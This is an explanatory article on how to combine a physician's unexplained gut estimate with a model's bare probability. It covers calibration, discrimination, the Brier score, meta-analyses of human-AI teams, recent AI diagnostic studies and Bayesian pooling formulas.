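# Combining human judgment with model confidence when neither side can give reasons

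## What a gut estimate and a bare probability contain

People who make difficult decisions about individual cases increasingly have a model's estimate as well as their own. A doctor examines a patient while a model computes the patient's risk from the record, or a radiologist reads an image that software has already scored. Researchers in medicine, psychology and computer science study how to combine two such judgments into one decision. When the person can explain what they noticed, or the model lists the findings that raised its score, it's possible to compare evidence. Often, though, the person has only a hunch and the model gives only a number, so whoever makes the decision has to use both without knowing what either is based on.

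Suppose one in five patients with a certain set of complaints has a particular serious illness. A physician examines one of these patients and puts the chance of that illness at 60%. A model given the patient's record estimates 70%. The physician can explain the estimate only by saying that something about this patient looks wrong, and the model outputs only its number. It isn't obvious what the team should believe. 65% seems a sensible compromise, but there are also decent arguments for ignoring one of the two numbers, and for settling on a probability higher than both.

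The physician's 60% is a gut estimate, which is a probability or verdict that a person gives on a case without being able to say why. The 70% is a model probability, which is the number a model assigns to an outcome or to its own answer. Here it comes without an explanation.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The base rate is how often the outcome occurs among cases of this kind before anyone looks at the particular one, so 20% here. Odds express a probability as a ratio of ill to well. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and a probability of 60% is odds of 3 to 2, or 1.5. (To get back to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds.)

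Odds are worth the trouble because evidence multiplies them. The likelihood ratio of a report is how many times more probable that report is if the illness is present than if it is absent, and

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

A family doctor's sense of alarm can carry a good deal of information even if it is usually false. In *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022) had 155 Spanish general practitioners (GPs) record after each consultation whether they felt alarm or reassurance. Within two months, 4.6% of the patients were newly diagnosed with cancer or another serious disease. The GPs had felt alarmed by 59% of those patients and 21% of the others, with a reported likelihood ratio of 2.8. Multiplying the initial odds of 0.048 by 2.8 gives 0.135, or a probability of 12%. This matches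 the share of alarms that proved correct, which means about seven in eight were false. Reassurance had a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowered the probability of serious disease from 4.6% to about 2.5%.

The same arithmetic applies to the physician's 60%. If 60% of the patients to whom this physician gives that figure are ill, the physician's impression raised the odds of illness from 0.25 to 1.5, a likelihood ratio of 6. On the same assumption, the model's 70% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 9.3. The 60% and the 70% both already include the base rate. How the team may use the two likelihood ratios depends on whether they rest on separate evidence, which nobody can tell from the numbers alone.

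### Calibration and discrimination

That calculation assumes the source is calibrated, meaning that among the cases to which it gives probability *p*, the outcome occurs in a share *p*. Suppose the model outputs 70% for a hundred patients. If 70 of them are ill, it is calibrated at that level. If only 45 are, it is overconfident. The team should then read its "70%" as 45%, which lowers the likelihood ratio from 9.3 to about 3.3. Anyone with enough past cases can make this correction without knowing how the source works.

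Discrimination is how well the scores separate one kind of case from another. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or often AUC in medical papers). It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen well one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. If two ill patients score 70% and 40% and two well patients score 50% and 20%, the ill patient scores higher in three of the four ill-well pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

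In *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (2024), 59 emergency physicians marked their impression on a scale from 0 to 100 fifteen minutes after a critically ill patient arrived. Over 2,484 encounters, their marks had an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.84 for a machine-learning model using the data recorded by then. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every physician had halved every mark, it would still be 0.90, but anyone who read the marks as probabilities would be badly misled.

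The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average, over all cases, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A 70% forecast that a patient is ill scores 0.09 if the patient is ill and 0.49 if the patient is well. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get their lowest expected score by reporting the probability they really believe.

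A source can be perfectly calibrated and have no value for telling cases apart. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest example, a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy, which has no calibration error. Similarly, if twenty of a hundred patients are ill, a model that outputs 20% for every patient is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which patients are ill. Its AUROC is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.16. Another model might output 70% for twenty of these patients, of whom fourteen are ill, and 7.5% for the other eighty, of whom six are ill. It is just as well calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.81 and its Brier score is 0.0975.

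Statisticians split the Brier score into three terms to show this difference. The score equals the calibration error, minus the resolution, plus the unpredictability of the outcome itself. Resolution measures how far the outcome rates in the different score groups spread around the base rate. Unpredictability is 0.16 for both models, and neither has any calibration error. Resolution is zero for the constant model and 0.0625 for the sorting model, which accounts for the entire difference between their Brier scores.

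### Where a gut estimate comes from

A doctor may have good evidence and still be unable to list it. *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) reviews twelve studies and starts from a definition of the gut feeling as an uneasiness that arises "even though specific indications are lacking". GPs in those studies described rapidly combining many cues and comparing them with what they had seen before. The cues included how a familiar patient sat or spoke, a change in how often they came in, and a skin tone that one GP could only call "a magnolia colour". Experience seemed to matter. Among patients referred on a gut feeling in one Dutch cohort in the review, 43% of those referred by GPs with more than fifteen years in practice had cancer within three months, compared with 26% of those referred by less experienced GPs.

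Experiments by Karla Evans and colleagues tested a simple form of gut estimate in radiologists. The radiologists saw a mammogram for at most two seconds, rated it from 0 (confidently normal) to 100 (confidently abnormal), and tried to mark the abnormality on a blank outline of the breast. Their ratings were better than chance but their marks were not, so they seemed to know that something was wrong without knowing where.

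Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018) doubted this in *Finding cancer in mammograms*. Their twelve readers saw images with a single definite mass for a quarter of a second. Even in dense tissue, where masses are hard to see, 11% of their marks landed on the mass, compared with about 4% expected from random clicking. Many of the misses were close to it. So some detection that apparently has no reasons behind it probably comes from a vague sense of where the mass is, plus a few lucky guesses.

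*Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) reports a result that is harder to explain that way, because some of the images had no visible lesion to locate. Twenty-three radiologists saw mammograms for half a second each, including 40 from women who developed cancer only later. Twenty of the 23 rated these images above normal ones more often than not, but the median AUROC was about 0.555, a real but very faint signal. Detecting it also takes training. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* found that untrained viewers performed at chance, however long they looked.

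Gut impressions also vary from one occasion to the next. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images twice. Only thirteen were consistent enough to meet the study's minimum standard for reliability, and none met its standard for good reliability. A physician who estimates a 60% chance today might have estimated 45% or 75% on another day for the same patient.

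### Where a model probability comes from

Engineers train a classifier by showing it past cases with known outcomes and adjusting its internal weights until ill patients tend to score high and well patients low. One deep-learning tool for mammograms applies a detector to small patches across the image and merges the findings into a single abnormality score. The score depends on a very large number of weights together, and no single weight corresponds to a clue that a radiologist would name. Researchers can map which regions of an image drove a score, but a clinic that receives only the score has no such map. A raw score also isn't necessarily a probability, so someone has to check it against outcomes before treating it as one.

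There are several ways to get a confidence number from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and they give different results. The easiest is to ask the model how confident it is in its answer, which gives its stated confidence. Another is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If seven answers out of ten are "ill", agreement is 0.7. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They drew twenty answers per question from one model, took the most frequent, and computed both the share of answers that agreed with it and the average confidence stated in those answers. Researchers can also read the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of its answer as it produces them, though many commercial services hide these.

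All of these are ways to state confidence in an answer. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this converts easily to a probability of illness, since 70% confidence in "not ill" is a 30% probability of illness. But agreement among repeated answers is strictly a measure of repeatability, and a model can give the same wrong answer ten times in a row.

A model's reported confidence can depend heavily on how it is asked. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing under a rule that punished mistakes. If each model had one underlying confidence, the formats should have ranked the questions similarly, but the rank correlations between them were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07.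 Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and in over a quarter of those cases the same model chose to pass when it could.

The same study includes a real example of the constant model. The models got 28% of 842 questions right. Confidence from the verbal labels stayed close to 28%, which gave it about half the calibration error of agreement among ten answers. But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), so a buyer who looked only at calibration would have picked the worse signal.

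Agreement between answers isn't always the best measure of confidence. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three larger models that reason at length before answering. In science subjects, a single stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.74, while agreement had 0.67 with two answers and 0.76 with eight. Averaging stated confidence and agreement gave 0.80 with just two answers. But *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.60 for stated confidence in four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for confidence derived from word probabilities. The ranking seems to depend on the model and the task. On Xu and colleagues' questions about detecting deception, every confidence measure had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance.

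Stated confidence also tends to bunch at the high end. Wang and colleagues sampled answers to mathematics problems from three reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%, with the same bunching when the answers were wrong. A "70%" from such a model might indicate serious doubt.

Stronger models can do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored fifteen models, since overtaken by newer releases, on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random and reporting 25% every time earns an expected Brier score of 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. Five of the fifteen did worse than random guessing, and the worst scored 0.367. Because models vary this much, the 70% means rather little to the clinic until someone knows which model produced it and how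 that model has done on cases like these.

### What the missing reasons take away

When the physician and the model each give only a number, a colleague cannot check their reasons. If they gave reasons, the colleague could weigh the patient after the physician mentioned weight loss, or notice that a lab value behind the model's score belongs to another patient.

Without reasons, the team also can't tell when the two estimates rest on the same evidence. Perhaps the physician's unease comes from the patient's pallor and the model's score from a low haemoglobin reading. Both then reflect the same anaemia, and the team has one clue but thinks it has two. A minute of conversation would be enough to discover this if the physician knew what had caused the unease and the model's output included a list of its inputs by weight.

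And a hunch has trouble getting a hearing. According to Friedemann Smith, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *GPs’ use of gut feelings when assessing cancer risk*, doctors use gut feelings often, but the feelings do not count as a legitimate reason for a cancer referral. The earlier review includes GPs who recalled specialists turning down such referrals for want of clinical evidence, in patients who later proved to have cancer. (These are the cases one would expect a GP to remember. Nobody tells an interviewer about the hunch that came to nothing.)

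The team still has the two numbers and, if it saved them, the numbers and outcomes from earlier cases. The likelihood ratio of 2.8 for a GP's alarm came from such a record, and no GP had to explain the alarm. The outcome must be independent of the judgment, which is easy to get wrong. In *Updating the International Early Warning Score with frailty and comparing to gestalt*, Candel and Veldhuis (2025) found that nurses' impressions of ambulance patients predicted critical illness with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a standard risk score. But "critical illness" included admission to intensive care, and Candel and Veldhuis suspect that the impressions partly predicted where the staff were about to send the patient.

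A joint record also shows how often the two sources are both high and what happens when they disagree. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021) used this pattern in *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*. They collected half-second ratings of 80 mammogram cases from 53 radiologists, ran the patch-sweeping tool on the same cases, and trained a simple program to merge the two scores. The averaged human ratings had an AUROC of 0.76, the tool's scores 0.79, and the merged scores 0.88. No one involved could have said what the radiologists had seen. The 0.88 somewhat overstates how well the method works, since averaging 53 people removes most of the noise in their ratings and 80 cases is a small sample. When the program used one radiologist's ratings at a time, the merged scores were better than the tool's alone for 34 of the 53.

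### Better than the human, or better than both

"The team did better with the model" can mean two things. Augmentation means the team is more accurate than the human alone. Complementarity means the team is more accurate than either member alone, which is a much stricter standard when the model is more accurate than the human.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two tasks that show the difference between augmentation and complementarity. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. This is augmentation, because the advice made people more accurate, but not complementarity, because the AI alone was more accurate still. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, so the combination achieved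 both.

Pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average but did 0.23 worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Most of those experiments predate today's models, but a newer study by Xu and colleagues also suggests that combining human and model answers helps little. The model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the study's best method for choosing between the two answers raised accuracy from the model's own 68.9% to 69.3%.

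There are five main proposals for what to do with the physician's 60% and the model's 70%. The first is to find out which source has the better record and use only its number. The second is to combine the two numbers with a fixed formula. An average gives 65%, while formulas that treat the reports as separate evidence give more than 70%. A hospital is more likely to choose the third, which is to show the physician the 70% and let them revise the 60% as they see fit. The fourth is to divide the cases, using the physician's judgment for some patients and the model's for others. Finally, some people would refuse to combine anything until at least one side can point to evidence.

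Choosing among these depends mostly on two facts that the running case leaves out. The first is whether the physician has private information, meaning evidence that the model lacks, even if the physician can't put it into words. The second is error overlap, the degree to which the physician and the model err on the same patients or in the same direction. A physician who has seen something that isn't in the patient's record, and who errs on different patients than the model does, is worth listening to even if the physician is less accurate overall.

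## Letting the more accurate source decide alone

The simplest proposal is to use only the number from the source with the better record. If that is the model, the clinic acts on the 70% and ignores the 60%. People who recommend this can accept that a physician's hunches have some value. They argue that a team with two bare numbers can't tell when to believe the weaker source, so it will usually lose accuracy by using both.

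### Clinical and statistical prediction

This view is much older than machine learning. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using information about a person to predict outcomes such as a student's grades or whether a parolee would reoffend. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information in their head, while in statistical prediction, a clerk enters it into a formula or table built from past cases. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both, and in nearly all of them the formula did as well as the experts or better.

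*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) repeated the comparison with 136 studies. The formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts on average. They were clearly ahead in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts in only 6% to 16%. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

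Consistency is probably part of the explanation. A formula always gives the same output for the same inputs, whereas many radiologists give noticeably different scores when they rate the same mammogram twice. That variation reduces accuracy even when the expert has good evidence.

In a large share of the studies, though, the expert and the formula were about equally accurate, and the best argument for the formula was that it was cheaper. Meehl also allowed an exception for the rare case where the expert knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks, such as that the person has just broken a leg. Most of the studies compared an expert alone with a formula alone, so they don't show whether an expert who sees the formula's result could be more accurate than either alone.

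### What happened when people and AI worked together

Vaccaro and colleagues collected experiments that can answer this for AI. Each paper had to report an original experiment with scores for the people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and enough statistics to calculate the size of the differences. A search of three databases found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These papers included 106 experiments, which provided 370 comparisons because many had several conditions.

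The measure is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. A negative value in this table means the team did worse than the better of its two members.

| Comparisons | Number | Team against its better member (*g*, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| AI more accurate alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
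| Human more accurate alone | 121 | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) |
| Deciding between options or giving a number | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Creating open-ended content | 34 | +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
| AI's confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) |
| AI's confidence not shown | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) |
| Explanation shown | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| Explanation not shown | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

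Diagnosis is a decision task, so the physician and the model fall in the group that lost accuracy. The losses were even larger when the answer was a yes or no (−0.53) or a number (−0.81). Neither displaying the AI's confidence nor adding an explanation made a statistically significant difference.

The effect of combining people with the AI depended on which was more accurate alone. When the AI was more accurate, the teams beat the people alone by 0.74, but people took only some of the AI's advice and the teams scored well below the AI alone. When the people were more accurate, adding the AI made them better still. Using the better source alone is therefore a good rule only when that source is the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain why the same kind of advice helped with birds but was partly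 wasted on hotel reviews.

There are several reasons not to read −0.23 as a verdict on combining in general. In over 95% of the systems a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the experiments mostly measure how well people revise. They contain little evidence about formulas. The baseline is also a bit generous, because it picks the better member after the scores are in. A real clinic has to choose beforehand, and when the two are close, the higher score in any one experiment is partly luck. (This can't plausibly account for a gap as large as −0.54.)

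The results also varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that almost 98% of the variation was not due to sampling error. In 140 of 315 comparisons on decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team outperformed both members. In one success, physical therapists corrected the features that a model had extracted about a patient before the model made its assessment. The therapists alone were 75% accurate, the model alone 87%, and the combination 93%. Given the average result, it's reasonable to expect an untested team to fall short, but that average is a poor reason to scrap a team whose record is better than either member's.

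### A theorem about rules that see only the numbers

A defender of the single source can also use a mathematical argument. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider two or more perfectly calibrated sources and a fixed rule that uses only their probabilities to return "ill" or "well". The score is the share of correct verdicts, and a source used alone is taken to answer "ill" whenever its probability is above 50%.

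They call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate source in every possible population of cases. This is a low standard, since it doesn't require the rule to match the better source. But they proved that a rule can meet it only by always following the same source, apart from an exception for sources that are completely certain. Averaging, majority voting and following whichever source is more confident all fail the standard.

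A made-up clinic with 34 patients shows how averaging can go wrong.

| Patients | Truth | Physician | Model | Average | Verdict from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | ill | 80% | 100% | 90% | right |
| 3 | well | 80% | 40% | 60% | wrong |
| 2 | ill | 100% | 40% | 70% | right |
| 12 | ill | 100% | 80% | 90% | right |
| 3 | well | 40% | 80% | 60% | wrong |
| 2 | ill | 40% | 100% | 70% | right |

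The physician is perfectly calibrated. Of the fifteen patients given 80%, twelve are ill; of the five given 40%, two are ill; and all fourteen given 100% are ill. The same is true of the model. Each of them alone gets five patients wrong: three well patients rated 80% and two ill patients rated 40%. Averaging their ratings gets six wrong, as does following the more confident source, so both methods do worse than either source alone.

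Calibration describes all the patients who get a certain number from one source. The physician's 80% is correct across fifteen patients, but none of the three whom the model rates 40% is ill. The clinic can't learn this from either source's calibration. It could change the rule so that 80% from one source and 40% from the other means "well", but the new rule would fail in another clinic where all the patients with that pair of numbers are ill.

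Certainty is an exception because it can't be diluted in this way. If a calibrated source gives a 100% chance of illness, every patient with that rating is ill, whatever the other source reports. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest one safe arrangement: one side makes the decisions, and the other steps in only to correct mistakes it is certain about. A 95% rating isn't enough, because the share who are ill might be far lower among the patients on whom the two disagree. In practice, very few people or models are right every time they claim to be certain, so the exception rarely applies.

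The theorem supports the single-source view less than it seems to. Always following the *worse* source also counts as reliable, so the theorem can't be used to choose between the physician and the model. To choose, the clinic needs a record of outcomes. If the record covers both sources jointly, the clinic can also learn from it how to combine them. In the example, it would learn that an 80% paired with a 40% means the patient is well, and using that rule it would get all 34 patients right.

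The warning does apply to a clinic that has only separate records, such as the vendor's test results for the model and an old audit of the physician's diagnoses. The clinic could tell from these whether the model or the physician is more accurate, but it would have to guess how to combine their judgments, for example by assuming that the two err independently.

The result also concerns verdicts rather than probabilities. In the same 34 patients, the physician and the model each have a Brier score of 0.106, while their average scores better, at 0.081. This improvement is partly luck, but as Peng and colleagues point out, averaging can never do worse than the less accurate source when the measure is squared error. Averaging is less risky for a clinic that wants an accurate probability than for one that only wants to know whether the probability is above or below 50%.

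### Evidence from 2026

Models have become much stronger since the experiments in the meta-analysis, which strengthens the case for letting them decide alone. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests and challenge one another. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested an early version on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physician or system starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. Another language model holds the case file and releases only the findings requested, making up plausible results for tests that the published case doesn't mention. A third model grades the final diagnosis and counts it as correct if any inaccuracy would leave treatment largely unchanged.

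*Science* published the full study in October 2026. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

Suppose the physicians and MAI-DxO make their mistakes independently. In a hundred of the difficult cases, only the physician would be right in about 6, and only the system in about 53. A physician who always insisted on their own diagnosis would therefore give up about 53 correct answers to gain about 6. To improve on the system, they would need a remarkably good gut feeling that could pick out those 6 cases with few false alarms.

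The comparison has some weaknesses. The technology site TechCrunch objected that hospitals normally give cases this hard to specialists or teams of doctors, according to a Korean news report, 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes.

A more basic problem for gut estimates is that the physicians had no patient to look at. They received every finding as text in clinical language, so a GP had no chance to notice an odd skin tone or a change in how someone sat. The study is good evidence about who reasons better from the same written findings, but it can't measure what a physician notices in person.

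A second *Science* paper from 2026, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* by Brodeur and colleagues, used real emergency patients. M3 Global Research reports 76 patients and identifies the model as OpenAI's o1-preview, which dates from 2024. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), the model's diagnosis was correct or close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. That is a difference of about nine patients, so it's much weaker evidence than the MAI-DxO result. The model worked from the patients' charts, which again omit anything nobody wrote down.

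Giving doctors a model has so far helped them only a little, less than one would expect if models are this far ahead. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, pooled 15 studies of physicians working with and without a language model and found a gain of 0.20 standard deviations. Their update covers research up to June 2026. It includes 42 studies and 101 comparisons and found a gain of 0.22 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.27), according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). Most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulations.

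That figure measures doctors working with the model, so it can't show whether the model alone would have beaten them. Together with the MAI-DxO scores, it suggests that much of a strong model's advantage disappears before the doctor settles on a diagnosis. But this is an inference rather than a direct measurement, because the studies used different models and cases.

The ALLIANCE trial by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, summarised in Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), has the same gap in its evidence. 82 physicians at seven hospitals diagnosed complex rheumatology cases, first unaided and then with either a certified AI system or ordinary search tools. The share whose first-choice diagnosis was correct rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with search. Doctors using the AI were faster, at 94 seconds per case against 206 with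 search, but no more accurate. Without a score for the AI alone, we can't tell whether it gave mediocre advice or the doctors failed to use good advice. A hospital would drop the system in the first case and perhaps let it decide in the second.

### More accurate overall, less accurate on some patients

A single accuracy figure can also hide a group of patients for whom the less accurate source is better. Suppose 80 of 100 patients have a common set of symptoms and 20 have an unusual one. The model diagnoses 76 of the common cases and 8 of the unusual ones correctly, 84 in total. The physician diagnoses 60 and 15 correctly, 75 in total. A clinic that follows the source with the higher total would use the model's diagnosis for every patient, including the 20 unusual cases, on which the physician is right almost twice as often. Using the model for the common cases and the physician for the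 unusual ones would give 91 correct diagnoses. To do this, the clinic must be able to recognise an unusual case before it knows the diagnosis, and it needs enough past cases to be sure that the physician's advantage on them wasn't due to chance.

Each case can still have a single decision-maker, with the human or the model chosen according to which is more accurate for that kind of case. Michelle Vaccaro drew much the same lesson from the meta-analysis in MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), saying that it can be best to "leave some tasks solely for humans, and some tasks solely for AI".

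Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer of an early draft of the meta-analysis objected that this misses the reason for keeping people involved in high-stakes work. Algorithms may well read scans more accurately on average, the reviewer argued, but hospitals worry about rare, serious errors in unusual cases. A physician who overrules the model a hundred times might slightly lower average accuracy but prevent one fatal mistake. The published paper acknowledges that people may be worth including if they reduce such errors.

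It's a fair objection to relying on averages, but it doesn't show that physicians catch the serious errors. They could just as easily cause serious errors by overruling correct alarms. To find out, a hospital would have to record each time a physician wanted to overrule the model, which of them was right, and how much harm the wrong decision would have done.

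## Combining the two numbers by formula

A combination formula is a fixed rule that turns the physician's 60% and the model's 70% into one probability. It treats every patient the same way, unlike a person weighing the two numbers in their head. There are decent arguments for several formulas, but they give different results. For these two numbers, they give 65%, 70% or 93%, or 47% if the illness is common enough.

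### Several answers for the same patient

The simplest formula is the linear average:

combined probability = *w* × physician's probability + (1 − *w*) × model's probability,

where *w* is the physician's weight, between 0 and 1. Equal weights give 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 70% = 65%. Whatever the weights, the answer can't fall outside the two reports.

The average doesn't account for the base rate, which is 20% here. Both sources put this patient's risk far above 20%, so both have found evidence of illness. If they found different evidence, the team has more of it than either source had alone, and its probability should be higher than both reports. We can calculate how much higher with Bayes' rule if both sources are calibrated and their reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether a patient is ill, knowing the physician's report doesn't help us predict the model's. We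 then multiply the prior odds, 0.25, by the likelihood ratios of the two reports, 6 for the physician's and 9.33 for the model's, to get odds of 14, or a probability of 93%.

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 patients are ill. The physician gives a 60% chance of illness to 1,000 patients, 600 of whom are ill, so that number is calibrated. The model gives 70% to 800 patients, made up of 28% of all ill patients (560) and 3% of all well patients (240), so its number is calibrated too. Under conditional independence, the model gives 70% at the same rates among the physician's 1,000 patients, to 28% of the 600 ill ones (168) and 3% of the 400 well ones (12). So 168 of the 180 patients who get both numbers are ill, or about 93%. Averaging the two numbers gives 65%, which would predict 117 ill patients.

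The formula has a shorter form that doesn't need the likelihood ratios:

combined odds = physician's odds × model's odds ÷ base-rate odds.

Each report already includes the base rate, so multiplying the two reports counts it twice, and the division removes the extra count. For this patient, 1.5 × 2.33 ÷ 0.25 is again 14.

Now suppose the illness is common among such patients, with a base rate of 80%. The base-rate odds are 4, so the same two reports give odds of 1.5 × 2.33 ÷ 4 = 0.875, or a probability of 47%. Both reports are below the base rate, so each reflects evidence against the illness. Two separate pieces of such evidence should lower the probability below both reports. The average is still 65% because it ignores the base rate. It matches the result from Bayes' rule only if the base rate is also about 65%.

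All of this depends on the physician and the model having separate evidence. If the model has already used everything the physician saw, and used it correctly, the physician's 60% adds no information and the answer is 70%. Among patients to whom the model gives 70%, 70% are ill, whatever the physician estimated.

The evidence may also partly overlap, as with the anaemia that shows up both as pallor and as a low haemoglobin reading. Suppose anaemia has a likelihood ratio of 4 for this illness, so it alone would raise the odds from 0.25 to 1. To count it only once, the team can treat it as background and divide by 1 instead of 0.25. The combined odds are then 1.5 × 2.33 ÷ 1 = 3.5, or 78%. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) uses the same correction for friends who all know that Southern California is usually sunny and then collect their own evidence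 about Saturday's weather.

| Assumption | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Equal-weight average, whatever the evidence | 65% |
| The model used everything the physician saw | 70% |
| Both noticed the same anaemia, and the rest of their evidence is separate | 78% |
| All their evidence is separate | 93% |
| All their evidence is separate, and the base rate is 80% | 47% |

The average isn't a very cautious choice here. Reporting 65% when the right answer is 93% adds 0.080 to the expected Brier score, while reporting 93% when the right answer is 70% adds only 0.054. Someone who had seen both numbers and thought 70% and 93% equally likely to be right would do best to report about 82%.

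The Bayesian formula also does well, getting all 34 patients right in the made-up clinic where averaging got six wrong. Twenty-eight of those patients are ill, so the base-rate odds of illness are 4.67. With those odds, the formula combines an 80% and a 40% into 36%, which means "well". But Peng and colleagues' warning still applies to a clinic that has never checked how the two sources behave together.

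### Two doctors who agree

Philosophers have the same disagreement about how a person should respond to another person's credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A popular answer is to adopt the midpoint between the two people's credences.

David Christensen describes a doctor who works out a drug dose and is 97% confident in it. An equally qualified colleague works out the dose separately and is 96% confident in the same one. If the doctor averages the two numbers, their confidence drops to 96.5%, so the colleague's agreement makes them less sure of the dose. Christensen thinks the doctor should become more confident, which is surely right. Each doctor had allowed for a mistake in their own calculation, and it's much less likely that both made mistakes and arrived at the same wrong dose.

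Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy, meaning that the new credence lies outside the range of the credences that went into it. Their argument for allowing it needs only one premise, that the colleague is more likely to report 96% if the dose is right than if it is wrong. The report is then evidence that the dose is right, so it should raise one's confidence, even if that confidence was already higher than the colleague's.

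Their proposed rule, Upco (short for "updating on the credences of others"), multiplies the two people's odds. For the doctors this gives 32.3 × 24 = 776, which is odds of 776 to 1, or 99.9%. Upco is the Bayesian formula above with a base rate of 50%, so a report of 50% counts as no evidence either way. For the physician and the model, Upco gives 78%, and using the actual base rate instead gives 93%.

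Upco also gives the same answer whatever order the opinions arrive in, unlike repeated averaging. Suppose a doctor whose estimate is 30% hears estimates of 50% and 80% from two colleagues. Averaging with the 50% first and then the 80% gives 60%. The reverse order gives 52.5%, and averaging all three at once gives 53.3%.

Upco suits people who can't exchange reasons. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) starts from the common situation in which someone learns another person's opinion but not the evidence behind it. It builds on a 2010 result by Dietrich, who showed that when the opinions are about objective chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

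Synergy sometimes goes too far. Suppose two people know that an urn holds some fair coins and some that land heads two times in three. They draw one coin to flip tomorrow. Each has separate evidence about which kind it is, and each gives heads a 60% chance. Multiplying their odds of heads gives 69%, which can't be right, because even the biased coin lands heads only 67% of the time. Their evidence is about the type of coin, so they should instead multiply their odds that the coin is biased. A 60% chance of heads means each is 60% confident that it is biased. Together they should be 69% confident, which makes the chance of heads about 62%.

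The same problem can arise in medicine. Whether a patient has an illness is already settled, like the type of coin, but readmission to hospital within a month depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. Two separate warnings about readmission should therefore raise the probability less than two separate signs of a current illness.

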